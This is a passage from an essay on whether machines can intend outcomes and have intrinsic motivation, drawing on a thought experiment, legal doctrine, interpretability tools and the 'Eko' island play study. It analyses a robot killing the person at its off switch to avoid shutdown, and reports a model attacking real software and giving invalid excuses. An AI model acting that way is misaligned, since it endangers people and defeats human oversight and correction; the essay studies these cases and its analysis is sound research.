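value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* with the outcome guaranteed

The guarantee applies to the action the agent did not take.

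### Ann and the switch

Suppose the robot assigns a value of 10 to a completed delivery, and only time and effort change that value. In case A, Ann happens to be standing on the fast route. Taking that route kills her and is worth 10, while the slow route is worth 6 because the parcel arrives late. If her death is guaranteed on the slow route too, that route is still worth only 6, so the condition fails. Ann's death was a side effect, although the robot foresaw it.

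In case B, Ann is on duty at the robot's off switch, and there is an 80% chance that she will press it before the parcel arrives. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Killing her makes the delivery certain but takes effort valued at 1, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If her death is guaranteed anyway, waiting is worth 10, which is more than 9. The condition therefore holds, and the robot intended her death as a means.

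The robot needs no ill will to intend Ann's death. Suppose its designers gave it some regard for life, so that any death subtracts *c* from the value of an outcome. Killing Ann is now worth 9 − *c*, and the robot will still do it if *c* is less than 7. If her death is guaranteed, waiting is worth 10 − *c*, which is still more than 9 − *c*, so the test gives the same result. A dislike of killing can prevent the act, but if it doesn't, the killing is still intended.

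The full version of Ward and colleagues' definition gives the wrong answer if Ann, unknown to the robot, had already decided not to press the switch. It requires the smallest set of circumstances as well as the smallest set of outcomes, so that lucky accidents don't count as intended. Ann's death gained the robot nothing in this circumstance, so the circumstance drops out of the smallest set, and the definition implies that the robot did not intentionally cause her death. Nobody would accept the same conclusion about a man who shot a witness without knowing that the witness was never going to testify. The simpler wording gives the right answer because it averages over everything the robot thought possible. The full version would probably give it too if circumstances could differ only in ways the agent could detect.

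### A definition built from criminal law

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) worked from statutes and court decisions, because he expects cases about algorithms' intent to reach the courts before legislators have dealt with them. For direct intent, he requires that the agent could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill if he hits. The result also need not happen, so a man whose bomb turns out to be a fake supplied by the police has the same intent as one whose bomb is real. Ashton also counts every necessary step towards an intended result as intended, which covers Ann's death in case B.

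Ashton differs from the others by including what lawyers call oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. His example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that it may not go off. Ashton holds that the man obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they are almost certain if his plan works. By the same rule, the robot in case A obliquely intended Ann's death. Ashton suspects that algorithms are more likely to do harm in this way than by aiming at it. He adds that oblique intent should be easier to prove, since a court need not identify the algorithm's aim.

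Ashton's definition of direct intent is less convincing. It allows the aim to be implicit, which requires only that the agent had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result. The robot in case A had the slow route, so the definition, read literally, makes Ann's death directly intended. It does the same for the deaths on the plane, which Ashton himself classes as oblique. He defends the clause by arguing that no court will believe that someone of sound mind who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires meant no harm. That is a good rule of evidence, but as a definition it removes the difference between cases A and B.

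Ashton also defines ulterior intent, a commitment to act in a certain way if some situation arises. This definition fits machines well, because an algorithm that has stopped learning is more firmly committed to its policy than most people are to their plans. A robot whose policy is to kill anyone about to switch it off has this intent even before anyone tries. Ashton thinks English law on criminal attempts might imply that such an algorithm is already committing a crime when its owner deploys it. He compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report* and expects it to cause problems.

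### Trying the test on real systems

An investigator won't have a table of a machine's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition of intent that relies on behaviour alone. The investigator makes an outcome certain in advance and checks whether the machine then acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the machine always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and if it departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

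They first applied it to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for running there, even though its trainers had rewarded it for getting the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

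Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help, because its advice changed once help was certain.

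In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if he had mentioned an apple. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then hinted at the fruit. One would expect this pattern from an instrumental goal, though the final goal came from the researchers.

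Their last demonstration shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once the knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for an explosive until the added sentence named it. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and seeing the name led it to favour being harmless over being helpful.

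*Compared to What?* (2026) explains why this keeps happening. Changing a fact in a prompt requires changing the wording, and a language model may react to the wording and not to the fact. For example, a researcher can tell a model that a patient is female by stating it or by changing the pronouns, and the two edits may produce different answers. The obvious precaution is to phrase the guarantee in many ways and compare the effect with that of irrelevant edits of similar length. Ward and colleagues present single exchanges, so they demonstrate how the test works but measure little about GPT-4. Even so, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition for judging deception. It assesses intent at the level of design, by asking whether the algorithm was structured as it was in order to cause the outcome. That may be sensible for regulators, but it identifies the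 designer's intention, and Ann's case depends on whether the robot had one.

### Ann, or whoever holds the switch?

In case B, suppose that Bob takes over Ann's shift before the robot reaches her. If the robot lets her walk past and attacks Bob, its target was whoever holds the switch. The guarantee test gives the same result. With Bob on duty, guaranteeing Ann's death would leave the value of waiting at only 2, whereas guaranteeing the death of the person on duty would raise it to 10.

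The robot could still have intended to kill Ann. A burglar who shoots a night watchman would have shot any watchman, but he still intends to kill the man in front of him. The robot's goal was to kill whoever filled a role, but once it had worked out that Ann filled it and planned its route around her movements, it had a plan to kill Ann. A weapon with a target profile may never form a plan to kill a particular person.

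The philosopher W. V. Quine drew a similar distinction in 1956. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or he may want only "relief from slooplessness". Philosophers call thought about a particular individual *singular thought*, in contrast to thought about whoever fits a description. David Kaplan pointed out that the FBI would not be interested in my belief that the shortest spy in the world is a spy, since I can believe that without knowing who the person is.

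Philosophers disagree about what makes a thought singular, but one popular answer appeals to *mental files*. On François Recanati's version, a person who meets Ann opens a file on her and adds whatever he learns from later contact. The file is about Ann because the information comes from her, even if much of it is false. A stored photograph used for face matching instead picks out whoever looks like it. A robot targeting Ann herself would need something closer to a file. The record would remain about her however she changed, and the robot would correct the record if it found that it had been following her sister.

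These kinds of aim lead to different behaviour when circumstances change, so an investigator could tell them apart in a simulation.

| What changes | Robot aims at whoever holds the switch | Robot aims at whoever matches a stored face | Robot aims at Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob takes Ann's shift | Goes for Bob | Goes for Ann | Goes for Ann |
| Ann stays on duty and her identical twin visits | Goes for Ann | May go for either | Goes for Ann, if it can tell them apart |
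| Ann leaves the job and alters her face | Goes for her successor | Finds nobody | Looks for Ann |

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can think about an individual at all. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen have argued that a word can refer to something if its user has a very slight intention, perhaps only to take part in a linguistic community. They saw no clear argument for or against language models having even this intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that speakers often need more specific intentions, for instance to settle what an ambiguous word refers to, and that language models cannot have them. This dispute is about words, but a robot whose cameras have followed Ann for a week has a causal link to her that does not depend on her name. It may therefore be easier to say that the robot's plans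 concern her than that a chatbot's sentences do.

The victim's identity matters much less in the law of murder. In the 1570s John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, she passed it to their small daughter, and the child died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, though he had not wanted to hurt the girl. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at another man in a pub and badly wounded a woman standing nearby. The judges held that his malice towards the man was enough to convict him. Lawyers call this *transferred malice*. If a robot tried to kill Ann but killed Bob instead, a court that treated it like a human defendant could convict it of murdering Bob. That conviction would not imply that the robot had intended to kill Bob, since lawyers need the idea of transfer only when the victim was not the target.

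An intention must also exist before it can be transferred. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought upsets him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Like Davidson's climber, Louis causes a death he wanted, but not intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude this because Louis would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, while Ward and colleagues stress that he did not know who the pedestrian was. On either account, a robot that killed Ann in a collision on its way to kill her would not have carried out its intention.

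### What the verdict depends on

All this assumes that the robot has something like a utility function. A programmer may write one down, but a language model's choices may be too inconsistent to fit any. Ward and colleagues' definition requires an agent to act in a reliably optimal way on a causal picture of the world, and they concede that it is unclear how far language models do so. People don't fully meet this requirement either, and we still say that they intend things. A machine's choices may only need to be consistent about the outcome in question, such as Ann's death, even if they are erratic about everything else.

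*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that does not use the machine's utilities. It calculates an "intention quotient", which places the machine's chance of bringing about an outcome on a scale from the lowest chance it could have given that outcome (0) to the highest (1). The gap between the lowest and highest chances is the machine's agency, and if it is too small, the method draws no conclusion. In case A, the robot takes the fast route, which is certain to kill Ann, when the slow route would spare her, so the quotient is 1 and the death looks intentional. The method then generates variations on the scenario and averages the results. If Ann is on the slow route instead, the robot still takes the fast one and spares her, so the quotient is 0. In case B, the robot would find Ann wherever she stood, so the quotient would stay high. This is a sensible way to collect evidence,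 though the result depends on which variations the investigator thinks of.

The choice of alternatives matters just as much for the guarantee test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would please his parents. The effect is more troubling in Ann's case. Suppose the robot could also have locked her out of the control room, which would take 3 units of effort and so be worth 7. An investigator who compares killing her only with locking her out will find that guaranteeing her death leaves the lockout at 7, below the 9 for killing her, and will conclude that the robot did not intend her death. The comparison explains only why the robot chose the easier of two ways to stop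 her. Including "do nothing" among the alternatives restores the right answer, and it seems reasonable always to include it.

The diagram can also mislead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the diagram shows the hit and the man's death as separate events, and only the hit stops the trolley, then whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it shows them as one event, the same person intends the death. One could excuse the robot in the same way, by claiming that it needed Ann only to be unable to reach the switch. Jonathan Bennett made the same point about the Terror Bomber, who strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends.

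Few people accept the excuse that an agent intended to hit a man but not to kill him when the agent knows of no way to do one without the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the hitting and the killing as a single event when the agent cannot even imagine them separately. The test therefore depends on how the robot itself represents the situation, which an investigator cannot determine by drawing a diagram. The investigator could learn more by offering the robot a harmless and equally easy way to keep Ann from the switch. If the robot took it, it had no use for her death as such.

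### Reasons given and reasons found

One way to test what a machine intends is to ask it. In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and must judge his intent from what he did and said. Language models often write pages of reasoning before they act, but what they write is not always a reliable guide to their intent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an Anthropic model that had attacked real people's software during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results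 in other companies' models.

If the model's answers reflect what it had represented when it acted, it foresaw the harm and its stated excuse was false. But it may have worked out those answers only when asked. The legal grades of intent depend on what the agent knew at the time of the act, so answers given afterwards are weak evidence for any of them.

A model's written reasoning has some effect on what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice was the correct move. The more settled the model's choice was, the less the sentence tended to change it (the rank correlation was −0.42). Much of this was because sentences inserted later had less effect, and the correlation shrank to −0.18 when the researchers controlled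 for position. Reasons that a model writes late may therefore have little influence on its choice, even when they sound like the grounds for it.

Ashton thought machines had one advantage over Moloney as defendants, because investigators can look inside them. Doing so is becoming more necessary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that inquiries into misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

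*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built for this purpose. A language model's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt numbers match the original ones, the more information the description must carry. After training, the descriptions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

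The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words such as "carrot", converted the edited description back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with the new rhyme. So the description had picked up a plan that influenced what the model did later, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

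An investigator might do the same with the robot, if it ran on a language model. She could replace Ann with Bob in the description of its plan and see whom it then pursued. She could also run the guarantee test by making the robot internally represent Ann as already dead. In case A it should still take the fast route, and in case B it should stop hunting her. She would need to intervene in this way because a description that only mentions Ann's death would fit both a robot that foresaw it and one that planned it. The lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates* has the same limitation. It shows which concepts a model is using at its intermediate layers, but "Ann" and "death" could both be active in either case.

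These tools can also find motives that a model does not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a contest in which an AI auditor had to identify a motivation that researchers had trained into a small model. With the new tool and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other methods. It still usually failed, even though the motivation had been planted deliberately and showed in dozens of odd behaviours.

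Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of a model's beliefs to check a description against. They can check a description's claims about the text the model was reading, and those claims are sometimes wrong. The mistakes tend to fit the theme of the text but get the details wrong. If the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Such mistakes hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, but they matter a great deal to someone who needs to know whether the robot intended to kill Ann or Bob.

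## What is intrinsic motivation, and can a machine have it?

The guarantee test may show that the delivery robot killed Ann because her death served its goal, but not whether that goal was the robot's own. A motive plausibly belongs to an agent when the agent wants something for its own sake and nobody has to pay, order or threaten it to act. Psychologists call this *intrinsic motivation*. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term for something narrower, which machines have had for years.

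### Doing something for its own sake

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A girl who does her homework because it interests her is intrinsically motivated. Her brother, who does the same homework for a good grade, is extrinsically motivated, though he may well work harder.

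The idea of intrinsic motivation came from observing that animals play and explore even when nobody rewards them. Behaviourists explained what an animal does by the rewards that follow it, and others appealed to bodily drives such as hunger, but *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts that neither kind of theory could account for this play and exploration. Ryan and Deci trace such behaviour in people to innate needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others.

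Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation with a "free choice" test. The experimenter gives people a task, with or without a reward, then tells them they can stop and leaves them alone in a room with the task and other things to do. The longer they spend on the task, the more intrinsically motivated the experimenter takes them to be. Ryan and Deci cite a review of many experiments in which almost every kind of tangible reward that people expected for doing a task made them less intrinsically motivated to do it. Threats and deadlines have a similar effect.

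By this definition, the only intrinsically motivated murderers are the few who kill because they enjoy killing. The heir with the pills kills only for money, yet he plainly intends the death. Ryan and Deci would agree, since they count homework as intentional even when a pupil does it only out of fear of his parents. So a machine that lacked intrinsic motivation could still intend to kill.

The heir's instrumental goals serve a final goal of his own, such as comfort. But if a machine has no final goal of its own, its instrumental goals presumably serve something its designer or user wants.

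### A reward that the machine computes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a task. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* explains that researchers call a reward intrinsic when a program computes it from the agent's own experience, without needing to know what tasks the agent will face. A person still writes the formula. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter definition. It counts an activity as intrinsically motivating if how interesting it is depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics", so a robot could earn the same reward for an unfamiliar teapot as for an unfamiliar person.

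The simplest such reward is surprise, or *prediction error*. Before each step the robot predicts what its sensors will register (ŝ), and afterwards it compares the prediction with what they did register (s):

reward = (s − ŝ)²

This sends the robot towards whatever it can't yet predict, which is often a good way to learn. It can also trap the robot. Nobody can predict the static on an untuned television, so a robot that finds one may sit in front of it for ever.

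*Learning progress* avoids the trap by rewarding improvement:

reward = average error before − average error now

Suppose the robot's average error is 9 both for the static and for a light switch it has never tried. After some practice, its error for the static is still 9, so it gets no reward for progress there. Its error for the switch falls to 4 and later to 0, so it gets rewards of 5 and then 4. After that it has no more progress to make and no reason to keep flicking the switch. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* classes this reward for progress as "knowledge-based", meaning that it depends on how well a system can model its surroundings. The idea has also returned to psychology, where *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* lists a drive for learning progress among the mechanisms that might underlie a baby's curiosity.

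The third reward has less to do with knowledge than with control. Klyubin and colleagues introduced *empowerment* in 2005, according to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), which compares it to wealth, since a rich person can do more things than a poor one. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors will register next. For a single step, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) writes it as

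empowerment in state e = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | e)

Here A is the action, S′ is the next sensor state, and p(A) is the probability that the agent chooses each action. I is the mutual information between A and S′. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), which is how varied the outcomes are minus how uncertain they remain once the action is known.

A robot at a crossroads can go four ways, and each reliably takes it to a different place, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a locked, bare room where every action leaves its sensors in the same state, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Varied outcomes don't raise empowerment unless the robot's actions influence them. If the robot stands on a trapdoor that drops it into one of four rooms at random, whatever it does, the outcomes are as varied as at the crossroads (2 bits), but knowing the action removes none of that uncertainty, so its empowerment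 is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) finds the same combination of variety and control in many accounts of intrinsic motivation. Looking further ahead can raise empowerment. Two moves in a row from a crossroads in a large grid of streets could give up to sixteen outcomes, or 4 bits, if each sequence of moves led somewhere different.

A robot that maximises its own empowerment will avoid being destroyed, because a destroyed robot has none. The computer scientist Christoph Salge tested this in a video game, with a companion meant to preserve the human player's empowerment as well as its own. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, he said the companion kept out of doorways to avoid blocking the player, shot the player's enemies, and occasionally jumped in front of a bullet.

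The companion also avoided the player, because Salge's team had programmed it to assume that people act at random, and a person who acts at random may shoot at any moment. Sometimes it shot the player, because its calculation gave the same result whether it fired or not. A player who dropped from ten health points to nine could still do just as much in the next two or three moves. By the guarantee test, the companion did not intend the injury, because it gained nothing from it. The team fixed the problem by making lost health reduce what a player could do.

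Hostility would need a different formula. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) mentions research that uses a multi-agent version of empowerment to produce either supportive or antagonistic behaviour. An antagonistic agent acts to reduce its opponent's options, and by that measure an opponent with no options left is equivalent to a dead one. But the designer decides whether the agent tries to increase or reduce the other agent's empowerment.

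### Thirteen agents on an island

None of these rewards specifies a goal such as stacking blocks. *Autotelic* agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") set such goals for themselves. An autotelic robot might set itself the goal of moving a cup to the left side of the table, try to do it, check the result, and record whether it is improving. It then spends its time on the goals where it is improving fastest. Researchers have struggled to make such agents choose goals that are both learnable and interesting, and some now use a language model to judge which goals are interesting, on the theory that it has learned human taste from human text.

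Even these agents have an engineered reward behind them. In *Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study that appeared in October, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) wanted to see what an already capable agent would do without one. They connected Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island, and called the combination Eko. The island had hills, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received text descriptions of all this and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

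Thirteen copies of Eko each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of the island. Every hour, the experimenters reset the island and cleared the model's working context, so only the files Eko had written lasted, mainly a diary and a notebook of techniques. The opening message was "Begin", and nobody set a task or a score.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out cubes in patterns, and tried versions of basketball and bowling. One spelled its own name in cubes and, after throwing the ring into the sea, built a heart as a memorial. Another drew a new figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. A third made its own rule against touching the ground and circled a monument by hopping between eight cubes. Some rested, answering each automatic request to continue with a single full stop.

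One agent built a monument to a juggling record and then tried to extend the record to fifty cycles. Its program reported success in 2.4 seconds. A single vertical throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent concluded that it had mostly been re-grabbing the blocks just after releasing them. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, although nobody had asked for a record or would have known that it was false.

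Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four marks of play: rules the player invents, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals the player pursues for their own sake and gives up easily. They make no claim about whether Eko enjoyed anything. A language model scored the runs, which is a weakness, although the scoring was blind to which model had produced each run. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each mark as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

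Firmer evidence that the agents learned something came from a test in which the thirteen experienced agents and thirteen new ones spent an hour each on four tasks that none had practised for.

| Task | After thirty hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
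| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the files. The experimenters confirmed this by editing them. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but a hard throw of the rock produces more. When they deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could stack blocks reliably only by throwing them, and it built taller towers once this note was gone. Six agents found that a block flies much higher if the thrower is in mid-jump. The experimenters hadn't known that their simulator allowed this, because a coding model had added the rule while writing the simulator.

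### How much did the prompt do?

All thirteen agents received a file called SOUL.md, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." A sceptic will argue that the agents were playing a curious character, as an actor follows a script.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file, and cut their own instructions to little more than where the agent's files were and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full instructions, with the file, to five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five that used Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These agents did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. So the variety did not depend on the description of Eko as curious, and that description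 was not enough to produce it. There were only five runs per condition, and the comparison counts which activities an agent recorded, so it would miss a difference in how long or how eagerly the agents pursued them. Still, the variety probably comes mostly from how Anthropic trained the model.

Other parts of the set-up are harder to dismiss. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. All of them, including the five without SOUL.md, received a blank notebook with instructions for recording techniques and untested hypotheses, which hint that there is something to find out. In a free-choice test, the person can do nothing at all, and nobody prompts them to continue. Cloos and colleagues established that a model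 under pressure to do *something* chose varied and rather inventive things to do, but not that it would have started or kept going by itself.

In the main experiment, each agent was also alone on the island, so it could harm nothing except its own towers. In early runs, before the experimenters isolated the agents, some had found other agents' runs and begun interacting with them.

### What models report and what they choose

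Psychologists also measure motivation by asking people about it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did this with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models. These were already old when the study came out in March. The researchers wrote 1,305 tasks, such as explaining code or counting to a billion, and asked each model to rate its motivation to do each one from 0 to 100.

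The models gave similar ratings when the researchers repeated the question, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and tended to pick the one they had rated higher. When a model picked the same task both times it was offered a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points above the other on average. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, but more weakly (0.33 to 0.41).

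Adding one sentence could change the ratings. Promising a $1,000 reward raised them, although a model has no use for the money. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered both its ratings and the quality of its work. Encouragement and incentives had mixed effects on the work. The ratings also resembled what people say about other people. Human volunteers expected a person, but not a language model, to be keen to help at an animal shelter, and the models reported that they were keen.

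Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they had motivation. This seems fair, but little of their evidence bears on *intrinsic* motivation. A model trained on a lot of text about which tasks people find dull might both rate those tasks low and do them badly. The free-choice experiment measures what people do after the reward stops, and this study had no such stage.

A second study from March, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), looked at choices in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and then guesses its ingredients in order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and knowing some recipes helps with learning others. After the game, players take a surprise test on all six. The 175 human players received no extra pay for learning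 recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely intrinsically motivated. The researchers ran each of five models through a text version 50 times.

| Player | Correct while free to choose | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as on the turn before |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
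| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur (trained to imitate people in experiments) | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe, usually an easy one, and brewed it until the game ended. Its median test score was 17%, the score expected of a player who knew exactly one of the six recipes. Asking it to reason step by step made it more repetitive. People moved between potions, learned more of them, and then often practised them in rotation. Molinaro and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to *reward hacking*, which means exploiting whatever earns a reward, though here nobody was rewarding the models. Stranger still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often in every run, and rarely brewed it correctly. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved at all like a curious person, and even its runs varied less from one another than people do.

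This result is hard to compare with the island, where agents filled thirty hours with new projects. The models in the potion game date from 2025, are older than Opus 4.7, and had six options and no notebook. Molinaro and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.4 on the version that people had played, and their conclusions held. Whether a model seems curious evidently depends a good deal on the model and its setting. The same is true of people, though probably to a lesser extent. Ryan and Deci observe that nobody is intrinsically motivated by every task.

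### Having something to lose

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, would not be impressed by any of this. He works in the *enactive approach*, which holds that caring about anything starts with a living system's need to keep itself going. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes his view.

It builds on *autopoiesis*, or self-creation, a term coined by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. The standard example is a cell, whose chemical reactions make the parts that carry out those reactions, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in this. A cell has to let matter and energy in to make itself, but it has to keep them out to remain distinct from its surroundings. No fixed balance would work, so the cell must keep adjusting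 what it lets through according to its own state and its surroundings. This is why, on Di Paolo's view, things can be good or bad *for* a cell, as sugar is good for a cell that would fall apart without it.

A system cares intrinsically, then, only if its continued existence is precarious and depends on what it does. Nothing a language model writes puts its existence at risk, since even a terrible answer leaves its weights unchanged. The same was true on the island, where an agent that walked off the edge reappeared unharmed at its starting place. One agent exploited this by laying the ring at the starting place, stepping off the edge, and coming back wearing it.

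Di Paolo leaves open the possibility that an artificial system could care. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them. Using them makes it overheat, and it needs those same skills to cool down and recharge. Such a robot "would not be indifferent to anything it does", he said. It would also be a poor servant, because it might ask to put off a job until the next day.

Some researchers have tried to link empowerment to the enactivist account, since an agent's empowerment falls to zero when it dies. An enactivist can reply that empowerment is only a calculated value, and that if it falls to zero in Salge's game, the program that computes it keeps running as before.

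Functionalist philosophers of mind reject the demand for precariousness. They hold that a state is a desire because of what causes it and what it does, such as directing a search for means, outweighing other considerations, and ending once the agent has what it wanted. It doesn't matter what the state is made of or whether its owner can die. Nahum and colleagues adopt a simpler, purely behavioural version of this view when they argue that motivation can be studied through its effects on action. In a similar dispute about creativity, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that AI agents are creative if judged by their products, but not if judged by the process and the person behind them.

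The functionalist seems to have the better case on whether a machine *intends* something. A man who plans to shoot his former employer and then himself is not acting to stay alive, yet nobody doubts that he intends both deaths. Di Paolo could answer that the man can want anything only because he is a living body that has had to keep itself going. Wanting may well have begun that way, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could produce a state that plays the same role. If such a state led a robot to hunt Ann, she would be in the same danger.

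Di Paolo's requirement is more persuasive as an account of whose goal a robot is pursuing. His robot is itself harmed if it fails, whereas a delivery robot's failure harms its owner.

### Whose motive would it be?

A motive can be an agent's own even if someone else put it there. Ryan and Deci arrange extrinsic motives on a scale. At one end, a person acts only to get a reward or avoid a punishment. Further along, he acts to avoid guilt or to feel proud, and further still, he acts because he has come to accept that the action is important. A man who was recruited to a cause and now kills for it without orders has a motive of his own in this last sense, even though it began with his recruiters.

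One could place machines on a similar scale. The models that responded more keenly when promised $1,000 belong near the lower end, because the motive lasted only while the promise was in the prompt. Claude's inventiveness on the island belongs somewhat higher, because it persisted after the lines about curiosity were removed. A goal instilled by training would rank higher still if it kept guiding the machine when nobody was rewarding it or asking for it. Such a goal would not need to be intrinsic in the psychologists' sense, and the heir's goal is not intrinsic in that sense either.

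More modestly, rewards like learning progress may lead an agent to particular goals that its designer never thought of. The designer writes the formula, but evolution gave people hunger and curiosity, and we don't usually conclude that the meals and hobbies they choose are evolution's choices rather than their own. The comparison is imperfect because designers have purposes and evolution doesn't. If a designer writes a formula that makes an agent reduce somebody else's options, the hostility belongs to the designer.

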